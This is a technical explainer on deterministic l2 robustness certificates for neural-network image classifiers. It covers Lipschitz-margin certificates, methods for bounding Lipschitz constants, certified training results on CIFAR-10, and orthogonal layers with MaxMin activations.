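# Deterministic l2 robustness certificates for neural networks: methods, improvements and the cost in accuracy

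## What does a deterministic l2 certificate guarantee, and how is it computed?

A deterministic l2 robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input smaller than a stated Euclidean distance can alter the class a neural network assigns to it. Most research on these certificates concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture as a list of numbers and output a score, or logit, for each class. The network assigns the picture to the class with the highest score.

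The demand for proofs comes from adversarial examples, inputs that differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones but that the network puts in a different class. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces their discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues found them through work in computer security, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found them in deep image classifiers and named them. Random noise seldom produces such an input unless the noise is large, but an attack algorithm can find one with little computation.

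The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training image, an attack algorithm searches for the small alteration that most increases the network's loss, and the network then trains on the altered image. Because the search is approximate, the procedure minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and a better search may later find a more damaging alteration, as has often happened. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that other researchers found many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool, but the training provides no way to prove it.

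### Distance, radius and accuracy

The l2 distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Researchers rescale these values from the 0 to 255 range used in image files to a range of 0 to 1.

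A certified radius at an input is a distance within which the network's prediction provably does not change. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot increase as ε grows.

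*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) reports clean, attacked and certified accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network. Averaged over five training runs, clean accuracy was 75.33%. When attacks could alter each image by an l2 distance of up to 36/255, accuracy fell to 67.66% under a ten-step gradient attack and to 65.13% under AutoAttack, a suite of stronger attacks. Certified accuracy at the same radius was 59.16%. Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, so the true value is between 59.16% and 65.13%. The gap between the bounds consists of images on which every attack failed but robustness was not proved.

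Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 usually refer to the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. An attacker with such a budget can spend it all on one colour value or spread it over many:

| Radius | As a decimal | Largest change to one colour value | Equal change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 36 levels | 0.65 of a level |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 72 levels | 1.30 levels |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 108 levels | 1.95 levels |

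These are small changes. The most drastic single change in the table recolours one pixel, and an ordinary image file cannot store a uniform change of 0.65 of a level. At 36/255, an attacker limited to whole levels could change at most 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one level each.

### Where the standard radii come from

The number 36/255 goes back to Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Their main experiments used another measure of distance, the l∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, and one of their limits for CIFAR-10 was 2/255. For a supplementary set of l2 experiments they wanted a ball of roughly the same volume as the cube that this limit describes. They converted with the rule

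ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞,

where d is the number of input dimensions, and noted that the rule overestimates by a constant factor. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, d is 784 and an l∞ limit of 0.1 becomes an l2 radius of 1.58. That is the figure they used. They added that any two different digits in the data lie at least 3.24 apart, so the radius is about half the smallest such distance.

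The standard CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 seems to come from applying the rule with d = 1,024, the number of pixels, which gives 36.1/255. But the volume argument requires the number of colour values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR image and gives 62.5/255. This doesn't make any certificate at 36/255 less valid, but it does mean that the radius marks no natural threshold, such as the point where an alteration becomes visible.

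Later papers kept the radius of 36/255 so that readers could compare results. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare its networks with those of Wong and colleagues. Trockman and Kolter kept it "for consistency" with both, and *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) took it from Li, Haque and colleagues. The other two radii, 72/255 and 108/255, are two and three times as large. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) reported results at 108/255 as well as 36/255 because the certified accuracy of earlier networks fell quickly as the radius grew. For Singla and Feizi's method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 30 percentage points lower at 108/255 than at 36/255.

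On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, the radius is often 1, as in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). This is about seven times 36/255, but a larger picture has more values over which to spread a change. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a picture has 150,528 values, and a change of size 1 spread evenly over them moves each by 0.66 of a level. This is almost the same as the change per value that 36/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

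### Lipschitz constants

The certificate depends on one property of the network, a limit on how strongly it can amplify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. It is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two points. Any number above L satisfies the inequality too, and in practice certification works with a proven upper bound and not with the exact constant.

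The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. This is the most that W can stretch any vector, and b has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. A square orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves every distance. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows this by writing the squared length of W(x − x′) as (x − x′)ᵀWᵀW(x − x′), which reduces to the squared length of x − x′. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two points further apart and so has constant 1.

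A deep network applies its layers one after another, and their constants multiply. If g stretches distances by at most K and f by at most L, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · K · ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating the step for each layer bounds the constant of the whole network by the product of the layers' constants. This bound can be loose. Suppose the matrix above, which triples the first coordinate and halves the second, is followed by one that halves the first and triples the second. The product of their spectral norms is 9, but together they multiply every distance by 1.5.

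If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. According to Brau and colleagues, this is by far the most common design for certification. The network's constant must also account for any preprocessing of the pixels before the first layer. Many networks first divide the input values by their standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies every distance by four, which cuts the certified radius, measured in the original pixels, to a quarter. Trockman and Kolter got their best certified results without this step.

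### The margin certificate

With a bound on the Lipschitz constant in hand, the safe distance follows from the scores. Suppose that a network's score vector s(x) has Lipschitz constant at most L. Let A be the class with the highest score at x, and let the margin M be A's score minus the highest score of any other class. The certificate is the statement that the prediction stays A under every alteration δ with

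‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this in 2018 for classifiers with any number of classes. A short proof compares A with one rival class B. Let p be the vector that has a 1 in A's place and 0 everywhere else, and let q be the same for B. The gap between the two scores is the inner product (p − q) · s(x). When the input changes from x to x + δ, the gap shrinks by

(p − q) · (s(x) − s(x + δ)) ≤ ‖p − q‖ · ‖s(x) − s(x + δ)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

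The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second holds because p − q has length √2, since its entries are one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, and the scores as a whole move by at most L · ‖δ‖, by the definition of L. The gap was at least M before the alteration, so afterwards it is at least M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖, which is positive for every δ shorter than M / (√2 · L). This holds for each rival B, so A keeps the highest score. If δ has exactly the limiting length, two scores could tie, which is why some authors write the condition with a strict inequality.

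The √2 is thus the length of the difference between two unit vectors, and it gives a larger safe distance than a factor of 2 would. The factor of 2 comes from treating the scores separately: each can change by at most L · ‖δ‖, so the gap between two scores can change by at most twice that, and the safe distance is M / (2L). But both scores cannot change by the full amount, because L limits the movement of the whole score vector. An attacker does best to lower A's score and raise B's by the same amount, a. This closes the gap by 2a while moving the score vector by √2 · a, a ratio of √2. Li, Haque and colleagues proved the general form for other norms, in which the factor is 2 to the power (p − 1)/p for the lp norm. It equals √2 for l2 and approaches 2 as p goes to infinity. In each case, L must be bounded in that same norm.

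If a 1-Lipschitz network's two highest scores for an image are 2.1 and 1.6, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. The certificate therefore covers perturbations of size 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282) but not 108/255 (0.424), which would require a margin of about 0.599. The cruder argument, which divides the margin by 2, would give a radius of 0.25 and cover only the first of these. The other scores don't affect the radius because they are all below 1.6.

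Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the margin to 5 and the Lipschitz constant to 10, so the radius would stay at 0.354. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness without a bound on L to divide it by.

The bound L depends only on the network's weights, so it only has to be computed once. After that, certifying an image takes one subtraction and one division on top of the single pass through the network that produces the answer. Other ways of certifying a network need far more computation per image.

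The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. The bound is exact for some classifiers, such as a two-class linear classifier whose answer is the sign of a single score w · x + b. The Lipschitz constant of this score is ‖w‖, the length of w, and there is no factor of √2 because only one score can change. The certified radius is therefore |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, which is the distance from the point x to the plane where the score is zero. In a deep network, the boundary may be much further away than the certified radius.

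### Deterministic, but not complete

A deterministic certificate holds with certainty. Its calculation uses no random samples, and no alteration within the certified radius can change the network's prediction. Randomized smoothing certifies by a vote over many noisy copies of the input, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. The certainty of a deterministic certificate is mathematical, and a program that computes it can still contain errors.

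*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), classifies methods by which of two errors they can make. A deterministic method never certifies an input that is not robust, and a complete method certifies every input that is. The margin certificate is deterministic but incomplete, so when it fails to certify the example image at radius 108/255, an adversarial example may or may not exist within that radius.

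Complete verification encodes the network and the permitted alterations as a system of constraints and passes it to a solver, which returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem of Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. *SoK* reports that, if P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that complete verification would.

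Those results apply to arbitrary networks, but a designer can choose layers for which the easily computed bound on L is close to the true value, and train the network to produce wide margins. Nearly all the progress in deterministic l2 certification has come from doing these two things better.

### Stable is not the same as right

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. In use, there is no label, so the certificate relies on the margin between the network's top choice and the runner-up. If the top choice is wrong, the certificate guarantees only that the model "remains confidently wrong" throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues put it. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because the test set has labels, so wrong answers count as failures however wide their margins. It is also an average over the test set, while the radius for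 a new image depends on that image's margin and may be close to zero.

The guarantee also does not cover changes that look harmless but have a large l2 norm. If shifting a CIFAR-10 image sideways by one pixel changes its colour values by 13 levels on average, the l2 distance between the two versions is at least 2.8, more than six times the largest standard radius.

Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that training for an extreme enough radius would make such constant functions optimal. On CIFAR-10, whose test images are divided equally among ten classes, a constant classifier has 10% clean accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at every radius.

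## Why does an ordinarily trained network get almost no certified radius?

The margin certificate applies to any network with a known bound on its Lipschitz constant, but the radii it gives for an ordinarily trained network are close to zero. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari et al., 2023) reports that an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained without any defence had 87.5% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A gradient attack using perturbations of up to the same size reduced its accuracy to 32.5%.

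Even a perfect method could certify at most the 32.5% of images that survived the attack, so a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant accounts for at most 32.5 points of the gap between clean and certified accuracy. The other 55 points are lost because the network's prediction changes within the radius. A network for MNIST digits showed the same pattern at radius 1.58, with 99.0% clean accuracy, 45.4% accuracy under attack and no images certified.

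### How multiplying norms overstates the constant

The product of the layers' spectral norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant when one layer undoes what another has done. For example, diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and diag(0.5, 2) reverses this. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound for the pair is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1, with or without a ReLU between them. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 4¹⁰, about a million, and the true constant is still 1.

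The product bound is generally loose because the directions that consecutive matrices stretch most do not line up. Each matrix stretches one input direction most and sends it to a particular output direction. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that the bound is exact only if each activation layer turns the most stretched output of one matrix into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation such as ReLU can only keep or shrink individual coordinates, so it can do little to align the two. If the directions are random and each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, the bound overstates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π at every activation layer. For five linear layers with four activations between them, the factor is π⁴, or about 97.

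Scaman and Virmaux measured the effect on small ReLU networks with two inputs, where a grid search over the input plane gives nearly the true constant:

| Linear layers | Product bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

The Lipschitz constant itself hardly grew with depth, but the bound on it became more than a thousand times too large. For AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, the product bound was 3.62 × 10⁷. With that value of L, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.0000002, about a twenty-thousandth of one colour level.

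Using too large a Lipschitz constant for an activation loosens the bound further. Scaman and Virmaux give a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues show that the exact constant is 1/4, so using 1 adds an unnecessary factor of four to the usual product of layer constants at every sigmoid layer.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so a layer of n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of slopes, and the constant is the largest spectral norm of the network's linear map over the patterns that occur. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers, by showing that an algorithm for it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a known NP-hard problem. Their approximation, SeqLip, searches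 the patterns of one activation layer at a time and multiplies the results. It reduced the bound for the ten-layer network from 19,248 to 2,463. An exhaustive search is feasible up to about 20 neurons per layer. Beyond that, SeqLip relies on gradient ascent, which can miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true constant, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, gave a better compromise. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) used it in a method called LipSDP. The method uses the fact that when the input to a ReLU changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. The product bound uses only the weaker condition |v| ≤ |u|, which would also allow the output to fall as the input rises.

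Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x), where φ applies ReLU to each coordinate. Let d = x − x′ be the difference between two inputs, let u = W₀d, and let v be the resulting change in the hidden layer's output. LipSDP searches for the smallest number ρ for which some non-negative weights λᵢ satisfy

ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₁v‖² − 2 Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0

for all d and v. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the inequality implies ‖W₁v‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖². Since W₁v is the change in the network's output, √ρ is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. The expression is quadratic in d and v, and ρ and the weights enter it linearly, so a standard solver can find the best values.

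For the two diagonal matrices with a ReLU between them, the weights λ₁ = 1/4 and λ₂ = 4 satisfy the inequality with ρ = 1, because the left side becomes (d₁ − v₁/2)² + (d₂ − 2v₂)², which cannot be negative. LipSDP therefore gives the true constant of 1, while the product bound gives 4. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP's bounds were tighter than SeqLip's and close to the true constant.

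LipSDP's computing time grows much faster than the number of neurons. With a separate weight for each neuron, it took 5 seconds for a network with 500 hidden neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. By comparison, a single convolutional layer with 32 channels produces 32,768 values from a CIFAR-10 image. Using one shared weight per layer is faster but gives a looser bound. A third version adds constraints that link pairs of neurons, but it isn't safe to use, because other researchers have reported counterexamples to it, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes. Fazlyab and Robey's group handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting a deep network into blocks of five layers, but they then had to multiply the blocks' constants, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

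Later work has made LipSDP faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits its one large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and helps most in deep networks. Yet *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods of this family as much less scalable than the product of norms. Making these methods more scalable can also remove their advantage over the product bound. The computation needed for ul Abdeen and colleagues' full program grows with the cube of the number of activations, so they split it into a separate problem for each layer. The optimum of each problem is the square of that layer's spectral norm, and multiplying the layers' bounds together gives the product bound again.

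The 2023 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues takes a middle course with a method called LipLT. It writes ReLU as half the identity plus a remainder, |z|/2, whose Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. The linear halves of neighbouring layers can then be multiplied as matrices before any norm is taken, which lets opposing stretches cancel. For one hidden layer the bound is

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖.

For the diagonal example this gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5, which is between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, but a GPU can compute many of them at once. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with LipLT, the average bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores was 11.3 with this method and 93.5 with the product bound. For an MNIST network trained the same way, the product bound certified barely 1% of the digits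 at radius 1.58, while LipLT gave a certified accuracy of 63.4%.

All of these bounds hold for every possible input, but a certificate for one image only needs a bound that holds near that image. If the input to a ReLU stays negative throughout the ball around the image, its output there is zero. We can then remove its row from the weight matrix, which can lower the spectral norm but never raise it. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses such local bounds. They must be computed afresh for each image, which loses the main computational advantage of the Lipschitz approach. Curvature-based certificates are also local, but they limit how fast the network's gradient can change.

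Convex relaxation certifies an image without using a Lipschitz constant. It builds a convex region that contains every score vector the network can produce within the ball around the image, and it certifies the image if the correct class has the highest score throughout that region. With an l2 budget of ε, the input w · x + b to a first-layer neuron can move by at most ε‖w‖ in either direction, so it has a lowest value l and a highest value u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear between them. Otherwise the relaxation replaces the ReLU's graph with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle includes points that no real input produces, and this slack accumulates from layer to layer. Wong and colleagues trained networks against a relaxation of this kind in the 2018 work from which the field took its radius of 36/255. Brau and colleagues judge that relaxed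 verifiers need less computation than exact ones but are still too slow for applications with even mild real-time demands.

### A steep network

No bound, however tight, can certify a radius larger than the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network trained without any constraint, gives the correct class a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the smallest standard radius. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

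A certified radius of 0.24 in a 1-Lipschitz network corresponds to a margin of 0.24 · √2, or about 0.34. The ResNet's margin is thirty times as large, but its safe distance is less than a third as long. Its margin drops by an average of 146 per unit of distance along that path, so the true Lipschitz constant of its scores is at least 146/√2, or about 103. This is a single image, but the attack figures above show that the problem is general.

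Ordinary training does not penalize steepness. The usual loss, cross-entropy, falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others, so scaling up all the scores lowers the loss on every correctly classified image but leaves the certified radius unchanged.

Adversarial training lowers a network's Lipschitz constant. In the LipSDP experiments on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues trained small networks against perturbations of increasing size, using either adversarial training or a method based on linear programming. With each method, both the Lipschitz constant and test accuracy fell as the training perturbations grew. But neither method directly optimizes the l2 certificate.

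### The first attempts to train for the certificate

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a safe distance from the gradients of score differences. If the gap between two scores is 2 at an image and the gap's gradient is never longer than 5 in the surrounding region, the gap cannot close within a distance of 0.4. They then added a training penalty on the length of these gradients at the training images, which makes the network flatter there. But the guarantee depends on the largest gradient anywhere in the neighbourhood, and a small gradient at one point does not limit the gradient a short distance away.

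Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in the same year, penalise the weights instead. Brau and colleagues give the penalty for a weight matrix W as

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, in which case the layer preserves all distances. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty alone changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and it converges to 1.

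That convergence requires many steps on the penalty alone. In training, the classification loss also changes the weights, and a full correction after every update would take too much computation, so the method takes only a few steps each time. The weight matrices end up close to orthogonal, but not exactly orthogonal, and the small errors multiply across layers. If each of fifty layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound is 11.5, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. One can still measure the norms after training and use them to certify, but the penalty does not guarantee any particular value in advance. For convolutions, the extended version of the penalty does not even have a proof of convergence. Orthogonal layers avoid the problem because their construction fixes every singular value at 1.

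Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues published in 2018 together with their certificate, puts the certificate into the loss. For a target radius ε, it subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The correct class then stays ahead only if the margin exceeds √2 · L · ε, which is the condition for a certificate at radius ε. At ε = 36/255, the subtracted amount is 0.20 if L is 1, and 200 if L is 1,000. Training can reduce the loss by widening the margins or by lowering L. Scaling up the scores no longer gives an uncertified image a low loss, because the subtracted amount grows in proportion.

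Later methods built on this idea, and the 2023 comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues shows how well it can work on a network of fixed size. All four rows below are for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 design from the beginning of this section. GloRo is a 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, and CRM is the training method that Fazlyab and colleagues built around LipLT.

| Training | Bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
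|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| GloRo | Product of norms | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, best variant | Local | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| CRM | LipLT | 74.8% | 64.2% |

Training accounts for most of the improvement. GloRo used the loosest of the bounds and still raised certified accuracy from zero to 58.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about ten points. Its accuracy under attack was 69.2%, about 11 points above its certified accuracy, compared with a gap of 32.5 points for the ordinary network. The gap is probably smaller because a network trained against a bound learns weights for which that bound is fairly tight. The methods with tighter bounds certified two to six points more, but they also differ in their losses and activations, so the bounds may not explain the whole gain. Two other variants by Huang and colleagues certified 51.3% and 54.3%, less than GloRo with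 its looser bound. Their best variant used MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values, in place of a form of ReLU.

### What can be certified without retraining

Someone who must use an existing classifier unchanged can still seek a weaker guarantee, that the system will detect an attack and refuse to answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a guarantee from the margin certificate. Suppose an attack of size at most ε moves an image x to x̂ and changes its class. Then x lies within ε of x̂ and has a different class, so no valid certificate at x̂ can extend beyond ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε will therefore catch every successful attack of that size.

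The detector also rejects clean images with small margins, and the bounds on L for an ordinary network are so large that it would reject every image. Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate. They run a short attack on the incoming image and measure how steeply the margin falls along the way. For a given attack, the guarantee holds only if this estimate is at least as large as a threshold that depends on the original clean image. This condition can be checked in an experiment, but the clean image isn't available when the detector is in use, so nobody can tell whether the guarantee covers a particular input.

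The experiments used VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Two versions of the detector rejected every successful attack in the main test, and between 62% and 83% of those attacks met the condition for a guarantee. These percentages count only the attacks that the researchers tried, so they are not certified accuracies and do not establish how the detectors would handle other perturbations. The detectors rejected about 15% of clean images at ε = 0.05, 30% at 0.1, 75% at 0.3 and 93% at 0.5. The standard radius of 36/255, or 0.141, lies between the settings of 0.1 and 0.3.

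Some attacks were designed against the detector and searched for a misclassified image with as wide a margin as possible. The detectors still caught all of them on CIFAR-10, but the share covered by the guarantee fell to between 3% and 31%. A more cautious estimate of the steepness, taken from several trial attacks, raised that share to between 68% and 99.5%. It also required more computation and increased the share of clean images rejected by up to seven percentage points in the main tests.

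A flatter network also helps here. When Zhang and colleagues applied one of the detectors to an adversarially trained VGG16, the share of clean images rejected at ε = 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%. But adversarial training requires retraining the classifier, which the detector was meant to avoid.

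## How can every layer be made to preserve distances?

A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but it can be hard to train. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss from the output back towards the input, multiplying it at each layer by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes at the current input. No singular value of a 1-Lipschitz layer's Jacobian exceeds 1, so this multiplication can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. If each of 40 layers shortens it by 10%, only about 1.5% of its length reaches the first layer, which then learns very slowly.

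The shrinkage also leaves the certified radius well short of the true distance to the decision boundary. The certificate assumes that the scores change as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows. If the layers shrink everything that passes through them, the scores change much more slowly and the margins stay narrow.

Li, Haque and colleagues call this problem gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. The remedy is to make each layer gradient norm preserving, which means that its Jacobian J satisfies

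‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖

for every gradient g. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, J is then an orthogonal matrix, and the layer also preserves lengths in the forward direction. With fewer outputs than inputs, a layer can preserve every gradient but must bring some inputs closer together. With more outputs than inputs, it can preserve every distance but must shorten some gradients. Classifiers mostly narrow from input to output, and in the networks of Li, Haque and colleagues usually only the first layer widened.

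### Why ReLU fails and MaxMin does not

During backpropagation, ReLU sets the gradient to zero at every inactive unit, meaning one whose input is negative. If the second of two units is inactive, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), and its length drops from 5 to 3. The gradient is guaranteed to keep its length only when every unit that affects the output is active, but then ReLU changes nothing and the network is linear.

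*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each number separately and never decrease. It proves that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. These networks therefore cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The usual ReLU construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two weight matrices of spectral norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

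As a replacement, Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, which turns the pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix wherever there are no ties. Backpropagation therefore turns the gradient (3, 4) into either (3, 4) or (4, 3), both of which have length 5. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) describes GroupSort as a special case of a larger family, the Householder activations.

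A network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly using weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. MaxMin does not preserve all distances, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (2, 1). It folds the plane along the line where its two inputs are equal, and this folding makes the network nonlinear.

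Anil and colleagues measured how much the choice of activation function matters by training 1-Lipschitz networks to reproduce cones with slope 1, where the best possible score was 1. With 128 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.60 and MaxMin networks 0.95. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.49 and 0.88. Sorting the entire layer gave 1.00 in every case but was often harder to train than MaxMin. They also trained networks on MNIST digits with layers that allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10. The ReLU network's slopes reached only about 8, while the GroupSort network's came much closer to the limit. In tightly constrained ReLU networks, up to about 10% of the units were active on every training image, so they acted linearly on those images.

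The linear layers need a similar restriction, because limiting only their largest singular value lets the others shrink. Li, Haque and colleagues illustrate this by maximising 2a + b, where a and b are the two diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix and may not exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1, but each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, so dividing both by the larger entry after every step, as spectral normalization does, leads to a = 1 and b = 0.5. Setting every singular value to 1 avoids this. Anil and colleagues show that if a norm-constrained network has one output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, all its weight matrices can be replaced by ones whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function the network computes.

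### From free parameters to an orthogonal matrix

An ordinary gradient step on an orthogonal matrix W breaks the condition WᵀW = I. Most methods therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. Backpropagation passes through the formula to θ, so the rest of the training procedure stays the same.

Two such formulas begin with the matrix A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric: its transpose is −A. The first is the matrix exponential,

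exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so it is orthogonal. The second is the Cayley transform,

(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

I + A is always invertible because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix A are imaginary or zero, so it cannot have a zero eigenvalue. Multiplying the transformed matrix by its transpose gives four factors that cancel in pairs, leaving the identity.

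In two dimensions, every skew-symmetric matrix has the form A = [[0, t], [−t, 0]], with a single free number t. The exponential of this matrix is

[[cos t, sin t], [−sin t, cos t]],

a clockwise rotation by the angle t. The Cayley transform is

1/(1 + t²) · [[1 − t², −2t], [2t, 1 − t²]],

a rotation by 2·arctan(t) in the opposite direction. At t = 1 the two angles are 57° and 90°. At t = 10 they are 573°, which is more than a full turn, and 169°. The exponential makes a half-turn at t = π, but the Cayley transform only approaches one as t grows.

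This gap exists in every dimension because the Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes the transform as a one-to-one match between skew-symmetric matrices and all orthogonal matrices of determinant 1. That is slightly too broad, since a half-turn in the plane has determinant 1 but eigenvalues of −1. Neither formula can produce a mirror reflection, whose determinant is −1.

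The same paper gives a version of the Cayley transform for layers with more outputs than inputs. It splits θ into a square block U and the remaining rows V, and sets A = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV. Stacking (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) on top of −2V(I + A)⁻¹ gives a matrix that preserves the length of every input.

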